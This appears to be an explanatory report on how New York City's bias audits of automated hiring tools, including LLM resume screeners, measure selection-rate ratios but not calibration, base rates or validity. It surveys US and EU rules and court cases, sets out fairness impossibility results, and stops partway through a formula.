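# What bias audits for automated hiring tools miss about calibration and base rates

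## How hiring tools score applicants and what a bias audit checks

Automated hiring tools score, rank or reject job applicants, usually before anyone at the employer has looked at the application. Some analyse resumes, and others analyse questionnaires, recorded video interviews or computer games. A bias audit evaluates such a tool's effect on demographic groups. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers who use certain of these tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary of the results.

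The auditor compares how often the tool advances applicants of each sex, race and ethnicity. A large gap is a warning that the tool may be shutting one group out. The comparison doesn't cover whether applicants later pass the interview, get the job or do it well, so an employer can have a complete audit and still not know whether the tool's scores are accurate.

Estimates of how many employers use such tools vary widely, largely because surveys measure different things. SHRM, the US professional association for human resources, surveyed HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and 27% reported that their organizations used AI in recruiting. That category also includes interview scheduling and job advertising, so the share that screens applicants with AI is probably lower. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in HR, compared with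 39% of the whole sample. The sample is an unweighted panel, and SHRM gives its size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.

The figure must be lower still across all US firms. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found in a nationally representative survey that 18% of firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Hiring is only one business function, so at most 18% of firms formally used AI for it, though recruiters may also paste resumes into a chatbot that their firm hasn't adopted.

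Many sources, including Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), cite a much higher figure, 90% of US employers. It comes from *Hidden Workers* (2021), by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, who surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in early 2020, before employers had language models to screen with. The figure covers any automated system that filters or ranks candidates.

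### From application to interview

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) divides hiring into four stages: sourcing, in which the employer gathers a pool of applicants; screening, in which it chooses whom to interview; interviewing; and selection, in which it makes offers. The tools that score applicants are used in the screening stage.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics scored for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants went to the pymetrics platform and played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. Software converted their play into numerical features, and a model built for the position used those features to produce a score between 0 and 1.

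The tool then applied a cutoff, the score above which it moved applicants forward. In the version that pymetrics recommended for analysis, the cutoff was 0.5, with "recommend" above and "do not recommend" below. Some employers preferred finer divisions, such as red, yellow and green, or five tiers. On average, the tool recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position. The employer chose whom to interview, mostly from that group, and hired some of those it interviewed. The average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read, and Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection.

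An employer sees how its interviewees performed, but nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done. This problem, known as missing outcomes, complicates every attempt to compare a screening tool's scores with applicants' actual performance.

### Trained classifiers and LLM screeners

The pymetrics model is a classifier, a statistical model fitted to labelled examples. For each position, the positive examples were the game results of at least 50 current employees in that role, and the negative examples were random profiles from the pymetrics database. The employer shaped the model mainly by choosing which employees to include. A high score means that an applicant played more like the chosen employees than like the random players. It is not a probability of passing an interview, because neither set of examples consisted of applicants with known interview results, and the share of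 employees in the training data may differ from the share of suitable people among applicants.

Still, the model used data on the employer's own workers. Of the 18 vendors whose websites Raghavan and colleagues examined in April 2019, eight built at least some of their assessments from the client's data, while most of the others adapted a standard product to the client or sold one ready-made.

An LLM screener is a general-purpose large language model used to score, rank, or pass and reject job applications. An employer or vendor writes a prompt, adds the job description and the resume, and uses the model's reply as the verdict. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), researchers told fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone screen. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), researchers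 asked for a numeric rating of the candidate's fit, which the models returned in a field labelled "Final Score".

Neither procedure uses data on the employer's past hires. When an LLM screener gives a resume a 70, it has generated a plausible number for that resume and job description, without any count of how earlier applicants with a 70 fared. Local evidence can come from training the model further on the employer's outcomes or from putting examples in the prompt. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) puts sample resumes in the prompt with a judgment on each, so that the model can infer what separates a good resume from a poor one. Other language models made those judgments, so the prompt contained no information about who did well in an interview or a job.

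The form of the request also affects the result. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four models 210 constructed resumes for 14 jobs and asked for judgments in several forms, including a shortlist-or-reject label and a score from 0 to 100. For each model, they searched for the cutoff score that best reproduced the model's own shortlist decisions. The best cutoff was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. An employer that kept a cutoff of 60 when switching between these models could unintentionally tighten or loosen its screening.

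For two of the models, no score cutoff reproduced the labels well. Roy and colleagues measured the match by balanced accuracy, the average of the match rates for shortlisted and rejected resumes. It was 98.7% for Nemotron-3-Ultra but only 78.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Scores could also change a lot without changing the label. On resumes for a backend software engineer, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed the evidence for three required qualifications, yet the model still shortlisted the weakened resume every time.

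### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A bias audit under Local Law 144 starts from the tool's output, whichever kind of model produced it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, illustrate the calculation with 100 men and 100 women who apply for the same role. The tool moves forward 50 of the men and 40 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, here 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate:

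impact ratio for women = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

For tools that give scores but no pass-or-reject label, the auditor instead uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a group's applicants who score above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio then compares groups' scoring rates in the same way.

The usual benchmark for the result is the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule of thumb, enforcement agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a legal term for a disproportionate disadvantage to a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The ratio in the example is exactly 0.8. With one fewer woman it would be 0.78, but in a sample this small a gap of 50 to 39 could easily be due to chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore count a disparity as adverse impact only if it is also statistically significant.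 Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, as Gerchick and colleagues point out. An employer must publish the ratios whatever they are.

A practical advantage of the method is that the auditor needs only each applicant's group and the tool's output, and so can start the calculation as soon as the tool has run. Any check on accuracy has to wait until interviews or later.

### Calibration, base rate, precision and validity

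Checking a score's accuracy means comparing it with a later result, called an outcome measure, such as passing an interview, being hired or performing well. An applicant is qualified if they meet the outcome measure in use. The same person may be qualified by one measure but not another, since some people interview well and then do the job badly.

Suppose an applicant is qualified if they would pass the interview, and 60 of the 200 applicants in the example would pass. The base rate, the share of applicants in the pool who are qualified, is then 30%. If 45 of the 90 people the tool moves forward pass, its precision, the share of applicants moved forward who are qualified, is 50%. That is better than the 30% the employer could expect from picking applicants at random. The other 15 qualified applicants are among the 110 rejected, and the employer won't identify them because it doesn't interview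 rejected applicants.

Calibration concerns the scores themselves. A tool is calibrated if, of the applicants to whom it gives a score of 70%, about 70% turn out to be qualified, and likewise at other scores. If only 40% of them pass the interview, the score is far too optimistic, and an employer who relies on it will be too. Calibration within groups is the same property holding separately for each demographic group, so that a 70% is as good a prediction for women as for men. Personnel psychologists have long worried about its absence. The American Psychological Association's principles for personnel selection, as Raghavan and colleagues report, treat it as predictive bias when a test systematically over- or under-predicts for one group, and they reject the view that fairness requires equal outcomes. (Roy and colleagues also call their scores poorly calibrated, but by that they mean that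 the same number corresponds to different decisions in different models. They did not compare scores with interview or job outcomes.)

Validity is a broader term for evidence that a selection procedure measures or predicts something that matters for the job. The federal guidelines accept three kinds of evidence: that scores correlate with job results such as sales (criterion validity), that the test resembles the work, as a coding exercise does for a programmer (content validity), or that the test measures an underlying trait the job demands (construct validity). *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports a criterion validity figure for LLM screeners. Given pairs of resumes designed so that one candidate was better qualified, Claude Sonnet 4 picked that candidate 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

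A result like that is good evidence that a model can rank resumes, but it doesn't show that the scores are calibrated, because halving every score would keep the order the same but make the percentages wrong. Employers often have less evidence than this. Of the 18 vendors that Raghavan and colleagues studied, 13 published nothing about validation on their websites.

### Three faults that equal selection rates can hide

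The simplest fault is miscalibration, where the percentages or points a recruiter sees do not match the share of applicants who turn out to be qualified. The harm depends on how the recruiter uses the scores. Miscalibration may not affect a recruiter who only wants the ten best applicants, but one who interviews everybody above 70% will get a different group than they expected from the scores.

Prior mismatch is a gap between the base rate a tool assumes, openly or implicitly, and the base rate of the pool it screens. A tool set up for a pool in which half the applicants are qualified will tend to pass too many applicants when only one in ten is qualified. Base rates can also change after an employer installs a tool. Companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level positions as in 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If the additional applicants are less often qualified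 than the earlier ones, a cutoff that once worked well now passes too many people.

Cost shifting occurs when someone other than the screener's owner or vendor bears the burden of its errors. In hiring, that is mainly the interviewers who meet unqualified candidates. In the example, 45 of the 90 interviews end in rejection, and at an hour each they take 45 hours of the interviewers' time. Some of this is unavoidable, since interviews are meant to find out what a resume cannot show. But a vendor whose tool passes too many people loses none of those hours, so it has little reason to fix the tool.

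All three faults can occur with or without unequal selection rates, because the impact ratio does not measure outcomes. If the tool had passed 45 men and 45 women, the ratio would have been 1, and the interviewers might still have found 45 of the 90 qualified, or only nine.

Evidence on whether bias audits can detect these faults comes from the text of the rules, from mathematics, and from controlled tests that give LLM screeners resumes of known quality. Published audits, vendor records and field studies of hiring add evidence from actual use, but even the 4.2 million applications that Bommasani and colleagues analysed included no measure of how good the applicants were.

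## What the laws and rules require auditors to calculate

Local Law 144 requires a bias audit, and the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* sets out the calculations in the rule that implements the law. The rule doesn't require any data on what happened to applicants after the tool scored them, so an auditor can comply without checking accuracy or calibration or estimating a base rate. The federal guidelines that the department cites do require evidence that a selection procedure relates to job performance, but only if selection rates are unequal.

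### New York City's rule

The rule covers tools that produce a score, label, ranking or recommendation. It applies only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equally important factors needs no audit. The department defines a prediction as an expected outcome, such as a candidate's likelihood of success. The rule can therefore cover a tool because it predicts success without requiring the auditor to check which candidates succeeded.

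For a tool that passes or rejects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. The department illustrates this with a resume screener that advances 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women. The selection rates are 48% and 47%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.979. White applicants have the highest rate of any racial group, at 52%. Black applicants have a rate of 44% and an impact ratio of 0.84. The tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race the employer didn't know. The auditor leaves them out of the calculations but must report their number.

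The combined categories quickly become small. In this example, the lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American women. The tool advanced 7 of the 17, and advancing one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do, but the published summary must include the auditor's justification and the group's size and selection rate.

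For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares scoring rates, which depend on the sample's median score. The department's example is an employer that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". These are some of the results:

| Category | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 28 | 64.2% | 1.00 |
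| Black | 32 | 50.0% | 0.78 |
| Asian | 24 | 41.7% | 0.65 |
| White | 40 | 37.5% | 0.58 |
| Hispanic or Latino men | 16 | 75.0% | 1.00 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25.0% | 0.33 |

The ratio for Asian women is much lower than the ratio for women or for Asian applicants, so an auditor who looked at sex and race separately would have understated the gap. But some combined groups are tiny. The sample has only four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median, which gives them a ratio of 1.00. If one of the three had scored lower, the ratio would have dropped to about 0.67. The auditor can't exclude these four men because they are 2.4% of the sample.

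Four of the seven racial categories have ratios below 0.8. Because the law sets no minimum ratio, the employer could keep using the score, although the figures might help someone sue under another discrimination law.

The example also doesn't define "culture fit" and includes no check of whether applicants with high scores stay longer, get on better with colleagues or do better work.

Another weakness of the scoring rate is that it ignores how far above or below the median people score. Holistic AI, a company that audits such tools, warned in a comment on the rule that the metric can be misleading when scores cluster around two values (DCWP, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, 2023). Suppose ten men and ten women apply. Five of the men score 95, five of the women score 55, and everybody else scores 40. The median is 47.5, half of each group is above it, and the impact ratio is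 1. An employer with a cutoff of 60 would interview five men and no women. The auditor could detect this by using the employer's real cutoff, but for a tool that gives only scores, the rule requires just a comparison with the median.

### Whose data the auditor uses

The audit must normally use historical data, which means records of the tool's use on real applicants or employees. These records may come from several employers. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on an audit of pooled records only if it gave the auditor its own. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on an audit based entirely on other employers' records.

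Pooling data from several employers gives the auditor larger groups to compare, but it can also hide disparities at individual employers. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, and 40 of 100 men and 70 of 100 women at another. The pooled rate is 50% for both sexes, so the impact ratio is 1, although the ratio for women at the first employer is 0.5.

Pooled data would also be a problem for a check on accuracy, because base rates can differ a lot between employers. The rule doesn't require the auditor to record any employer's base rate, so an employer new to the tool can't tell from the audit whether its applicants resemble those in the data.

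If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the rule doesn't define, the auditor may use test data instead. The summary must then explain why and describe how the auditor obtained or generated the data. For an LLM screener, test data could be a set of constructed resumes, some deliberately stronger than others. The auditor could then check whether the tool preferred the stronger resumes, but the rule requires only the usual comparison between groups.

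The required calculations are a minimum, so an auditor can also check accuracy. But an employer has little reason to pay for that check, because the published summary only has to include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the numbers of applicants, the rates and the ratios.

### The federal guidelines and the validity study

The department says its calculations are consistent with section 1607.4 of the federal guidelines on employee selection, titled "Information on impact". The next section, 1607.5, sets general standards for validity studies, which have no equivalent in the city's rule.

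The federal approach grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that such a requirement can violate Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability.

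Four agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), set out how to apply the principle in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). An employer first compares selection rates. If they show adverse impact, usually by the four-fifths rule, the guidelines treat the selection procedure as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or takes a permitted alternative, such as switching to a procedure without the impact. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

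In the "culture fit" example, the guidelines would require much more than a table. Unless the agencies attributed the gaps to small numbers, the employer would need evidence to support the score itself, perhaps a correlation with supervisors' ratings of people it had hired. Without such evidence, the employer would have to change the procedure.

The guidelines also regulate how an employer uses a score. Evidence that justifies a pass-or-fail cutoff may not be enough to justify ranking people by the same score, because ranking relies on small differences being meaningful. A cutoff should normally be reasonable and consistent with the proficiency employers expect of their workforce. This cutoff standard is the closest the general standards come to addressing base rates, but it concerns what counts as acceptable work and doesn't require employers to estimate how many applicants could do it.

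The technical standards for criterion validity studies include something close to calibration within groups, although such a study doesn't establish calibration. Under these standards, a procedure is potentially unfair if one group scores lower than another and the difference isn't reflected in job performance. When a procedure has an adverse impact, the employer should generally investigate whether it is unfair in this way, if a study is feasible.

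However, all of these requirements apply only when selection rates are unequal. Employers don't have to conduct a validity study where there is no adverse impact, though the guidelines encourage them to use valid procedures. With a large enough pool, a tool that assigned scores at random would select every group at about the same rate, so the employer wouldn't have to validate it.

New York City's requirements are stricter than the federal ones in some respects. Federal agencies usually look at the hiring process as a whole and don't examine its components if the overall result shows no adverse impact. A screener that rejected too many women could therefore go unexamined if the employer favored women at the interview stage. The New York audit examines the tool itself. It also covers combinations of sex and race, which the federal record-keeping rules don't require, and employers have to publish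 the results.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Employers in New York are also subject to federal law, so a low published ratio could once have led the EEOC to demand validity evidence, but that is now unlikely. President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact policies in April 2025, and the EEOC approved a new National Enforcement Plan on June 4, 2026 (EEOC, 2026). The lawyers Brooks, DeGroff and Scroggins (2026) write that the plan commits the EEOC to removing disparate-impact theories from its investigations as far as possible, and to not starting or continuing lawsuits that rely on them.

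Five days later the Justice Department went further in a legal opinion. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's reading of the law is unconstitutional and that the agency's validation requirements are unlawful. The opinion would presume that employment practices are job-related. An employer defending a practice would have to show only that it was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.

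The lawyers argue, in part, that few employers can meet all the guidelines' documentation requirements. By their count, the guidelines list 34 essential items for a criterion validity study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. (One of the items is any statistical adjustment for "restriction of score range", personnel psychologists' term for one effect of missing outcomes.) The lawyers argue that many employers will find it easier to avoid liability by making decisions based on race until the numbers balance. Their main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the New Haven fire department faced a possible disparate-impact claim if it used the results of a promotion exam, and a charge of racial discrimination if it discarded them.

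The concern about balancing numbers is reasonable, and it may apply even more to New York's audit, where an employer with a low ratio has no official way to show that its tool predicts performance. But the office's solution would remove almost all of the accuracy check. A vendor could probably meet the proposed standard by plausibly explaining why its score is useful, without any data on how applicants performed.

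The opinion is not a court ruling, as the law blog The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) points out, and Title VII hasn't changed. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, and state agencies can still investigate them. The Office of Legal Counsel also accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination, so selection rates would still have some legal use even under its view.

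In June 2026 the office described the guidelines as still in effect, but federal agencies have begun to dismantle them. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to them from its hiring regulations. That change took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, though federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's regulatory agenda includes rescinding the interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. According to the EEOC's summary, the plan would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

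A rescission would not change New York's formulas, because the city wrote them into its own rule. The demographic categories are more vulnerable because the rule takes them from the EEO-1 report, a form on which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose abolishing the form. If the form is abolished, auditors could keep using the same categories, but the city might have to amend its definition because it would refer to a form that employers no longer file.

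### Two lawsuits against vendors

With the EEOC no longer involved, private lawsuits matter more. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than a hundred rejections from employers that he said used its screening tools. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that the company could be liable as an agent of those employers. In 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

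The Office of Legal Counsel expressly excludes age discrimination claims from its opinion because they rest on a different statute. These claims are still about unequal results, and the accuracy of the scores would come up mainly in the defense. Even then, the defendant needs to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, two job applicants rely on a different legal theory. Eightfold's software rates how well applicants match a job on a scale from 0 to 5. The plaintiffs argue that these ratings are consumer reports, like credit reports or background checks, and that Eightfold must therefore follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That law lets people see and dispute the information a reporting agency holds on them, and it requires the agency to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy".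 Eightfold disputes the claims.

If the theory succeeds, a vendor could owe applicants a duty of accuracy whether or not its tool treats groups unequally. No other US rule discussed here imposes such a duty. But it isn't clear that the duty would extend to calibration. Disputes about credit reports and background checks usually concern facts about one person, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. An applicant could correct a wrong employment date, but could hardly prove that a rating of 2 out of 5 should have been a 3. Showing that the ratings are miscalibrated would require the later results of many applicants, which no single plaintiff has.

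### Rules in other jurisdictions

New York's law was the first of its kind in the country, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). Several states have since regulated AI in hiring, but most don't require an audit. Instead, most apply general discrimination law to automated tools and let employers decide what to measure.

| Rule | Comparison of selection rates | Evidence of accuracy or outcomes |
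|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 rule (2023) | Required every year, independent and published | None |
| US Uniform Guidelines (1978) | Employer keeps records | Validity evidence if rates are unequal |
| California employment regulations (in force October 2025) | Optional, but bias testing can count as evidence in a lawsuit | Employer must show job-relatedness if there is adverse impact |
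| Illinois HB 3773 (in force January 2026) | None prescribed; bans discriminatory effects and requires notice to applicants | None |
| New Jersey disparate-impact rules (2025) | None prescribed | Employer must justify a practice that has a disparate impact |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (as passed in 2024) | Annual review for discrimination, with no set formula | Impact assessment must list any performance metrics the employer uses |
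| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2, 2027) | No set ratio; providers must examine their data for bias | Provider must achieve and declare an appropriate level of accuracy |

None of these rules requires a calibration test or an estimate of the base rate. California gives employers a reason to test for bias, since a court can consider the quality and results of the testing and how the employer responded. It also requires employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years, which would help anyone later comparing scores with outcomes. Colorado's legislature postponed its act in 2025, before it took effect. The version passed in 2024 required employers to report performance metrics but let them choose which ones.

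The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a check on the scores. It classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. In the instructions for use, the provider, usually the vendor, must state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The data used to train and test the system must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must take into account the setting in which customers will use the system. A provider that took this last duty seriously would have to consider whether its test data contained a realistic share of qualified applicants.

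The EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Once they apply, the provider of a hiring tool will generally assess its own compliance, whereas New York requires an independent auditor. The act also largely lets the provider choose the accuracy metric, so a provider could report how well its tool ranks resumes and leave out calibration.

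## What selection-rate ratios cannot show about calibration

An impact ratio uses only each applicant's group and the tool's output, so it can't show whether the applicants are qualified. Raghavan and Kim (2024) call tests of this kind "insensitive to accuracy" in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. This limitation follows from how the ratio is calculated, so it applies to both trained classifiers and LLM screeners.

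### Two tools with the same impact ratio

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for a job, and 100 in each group are qualified, meaning here that they would pass the interview, so the base rate is 20% in both groups. An employer tries two tools, and each advances 100 applicants from each group. Both tools select 20% of each group, so both have an impact ratio of 1.0.

| | Moved forward from A | Precision in A | Moved forward from B | Precision in B | Impact ratio |
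|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | 80 qualified, 20 unqualified | 80% | 80 qualified, 20 unqualified | 80% | 1.0 |
| Tool 2 | 80 qualified, 20 unqualified | 80% | 20 qualified, 80 unqualified | 20% | 1.0 |

Tool 2 does as well as tool 1 in group A but picks at random in group B, so it rejects 80 of group B's 100 qualified applicants, while tool 1 rejects 20. Interviewers who meet the applicants tool 2 selects will find that most of those from group B are unqualified, and they may wrongly conclude that the group is weaker.

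If both tools give a score of 80% to everyone they move forward and 5% to everyone they reject, tool 1 is calibrated in both groups, but tool 2 is calibrated only in group A. In group B, tool 2's scores don't help distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones, because 20% of applicants are qualified at either score.

A vendor could produce something like tool 2 without meaning to. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that the same information can predict an outcome well in one group and poorly in another. Raghavan and Kim describe how vendors often respond to unequal selection rates by removing the data that contribute to the gap, rebuilding the model, and repeating until it passes. If some of those data helped to identify strong applicants in group B, removing them could improve the ratio while lowering precision in group B.

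### Wrong percentages that leave the scoring rate unchanged

The scoring rate depends only on who is above the sample's median. Suppose a calibrated tool gives scores of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, and an update squares them to 81%, 49%, 25% and 9%. The percentages are now wrong, but the applicants are in the same order, so the same people are above the median and every scoring rate and impact ratio stays the same.

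Any change that preserves the order of the scores, such as raising them all by the same amount, also leaves the ratios unchanged. If the tool shuffled the scores of everyone in the top half, a recruiter who interviewed only the ten highest scorers would meet different people, but the ratios would stay the same because everyone in that half would still be above the median.

An early draft of the city's rule compared groups' average scores instead. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues at Holistic AI (2023) criticize both versions in *Local Law 144*. They note that using the median as the cutoff amounts to assuming that the employer passes half of all applicants. They tested this with a cutoff of 50 on 77,460 candidates whom a recruitment company had scored from 0 to 100 using ten different models.

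Filippi and colleagues made 20 comparisons, covering sex and ethnicity for each model. In three of them, some group's ratio was below 0.8 at the real cutoff but not at the median, and in one it was the other way round. With one model, the ratio for candidates of two or more ethnicities was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cutoff.

One proposal is to average the impact ratio over every possible share of rejected candidates. This would reveal disparities that appear only among the highest or lowest scorers. But it would not reveal whether a tool's predicted percentages are wrong, because the average also depends only on the order of the scores.

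### Errors that affect one group

An error in one group's scores, however, can change the order of applicants and so change the ratio. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example from criminal justice, the setting for much of the research on calibration and fairness. COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, did not take sex into account. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men with that score.

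A hiring tool with an error like this might have a low impact ratio, but so might an accurate tool if the groups' base rates differed. Suppose a tool gives every applicant a score of either 80% or 20%, and the employer's cutoff is 50%. In group A, 200 of the 500 applicants score 80% and the other 300 score 20%. These scores are accurate, so 220 people in group A are qualified (160 of the high scorers and 60 of the low scorers), a base rate of 44%. The table shows three possibilities for the 500 applicants in group B.

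| Group B | Base rate in B | Moved forward from B | Impact ratio for B | Qualified among those moved forward | Qualified among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores are accurate | 32% | 100 | 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| Tool underrates 100 strong applicants | 44% | 100 | 0.5 | 80% | 35% |
| Tool overrates 100 weak applicants | 32% | 200 | 1.0 | 50% | 20% |

The selection-rate ratio is 0.5 both when the tool is accurate and when it gives a score of 20% to 100 people who should have scored 80%. In the last row, the tool gives a score of 80% to 100 people who should have scored 20%. That error exactly offsets the difference in base rates, so the ratio is 1.0 even though the scores of the people moved forward are least accurate in this row.

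Interview results would reveal the overrating, because only half of group B's interviewees would pass instead of the predicted 80%. Everyone the tool underrated was rejected and has no interview result, so an auditor would have to deal with those missing outcomes to find the underrating.

Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024), in *Facets of Disparate Impact*, propose an index that uses outcomes to separate a faulty test from a disparity that originates elsewhere. For each group, they subtract the number of qualified people rejected from the number of unqualified people selected, and divide by the size of the group. The index is the difference between two groups' results. Comparing A with B, it is 0.08 when the scores are accurate and 0.20 when the tool underrates group B, so it does distinguish two cases that have the same impact ratio. (Both values are well inside the range of −0.3 to 0.3 that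 they derive as the loosest acceptable threshold.)

The index is zero for tool 2, even though it picks at random in group B. The 80 unqualified people it selects cancel out the 80 qualified people it rejects. An auditor who uses outcomes therefore also has to choose a measure in which opposite errors don't cancel.

An auditor can detect one kind of distortion without outcome data by submitting the same application under two names associated with different groups. If the decision changes, the name alone changed it. *AgentFairBench* (2026) explains that an impact ratio can't provide this evidence. But a tool could pass this test and still underrate group B because of something else in the applications, such as career breaks or unfamiliar universities.

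### Why accurate scores can produce unequal selection rates

The accurate tool in the table applies the same cutoff to everyone, and its scores are calibrated for both groups, but its selection-rate ratio is far below 0.8. Calibration means that in each group, 80% of the people with a score of 80% are qualified, and likewise for every other score. A group's average score must therefore equal its base rate, so groups with different base rates have different average scores. Usually they also have different shares of people above any given cutoff.

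Greater accuracy doesn't remove the gap. A perfect tool would select all the qualified applicants and nobody else, so its selection rates would be 44% and 32%. The impact ratio would be 0.73, which fails the four-fifths rule.

To equalize selection rates, the employer would have to use a different cutoff for each group or make some of the scores less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated such cutoffs for detaining defendants in Broward County. If the best single cutoff were a 25% risk of violent reoffending, equal detention rates would require cutoffs of about 16% for Black defendants and 31% for white defendants. According to Raghavan and Kim, developers of hiring tools mostly avoid methods that use an applicant's group directly because they worry that courts would treat this as discrimination.

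A low selection-rate ratio may still reflect discrimination, even when the groups' base rates differ. A base rate depends on who applied and which outcome was measured, and earlier discrimination can affect both. It also changes with recruitment. If an employer advertises widely to group B, many more of its members may apply, some of them less qualified. The employer may then hire more people from group B even though the group's selection rate falls.

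### What no score can satisfy at once

An auditor with good outcome data could compare calibration across groups as well as other measures, such as the share of qualified applicants the tool rejects in each group. But some of these comparisons conflict. The best-known results came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Defenders of COMPAS replied that its scores were about equally well calibrated for both groups.

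Both findings can be true of the same scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions, which in hiring would be:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Qualified applicants have the same average score in each group.
- Unqualified applicants have the same average score in each group.

They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The reason takes only a little algebra. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its qualified applicants and *y* the average score of its unqualified applicants. With calibrated scores, the group's average score is *p*, so:

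p = p·x + (1 − p)·y

Rearranging gives:

p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is a perfect tool, for which the fraction is undefined because *x* is 1 and *y* is 0.

In the example with accurate scores and base rates of 44% and 32%, qualified applicants score 64% on average in group A and 50% in group B. Unqualified applicants average 29% and 24%. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

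Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a similar result for decisions made with a cutoff. In hiring terms, the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool moves forward, and the miss rate is the share of qualified applicants whom it rejects. For any group:

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

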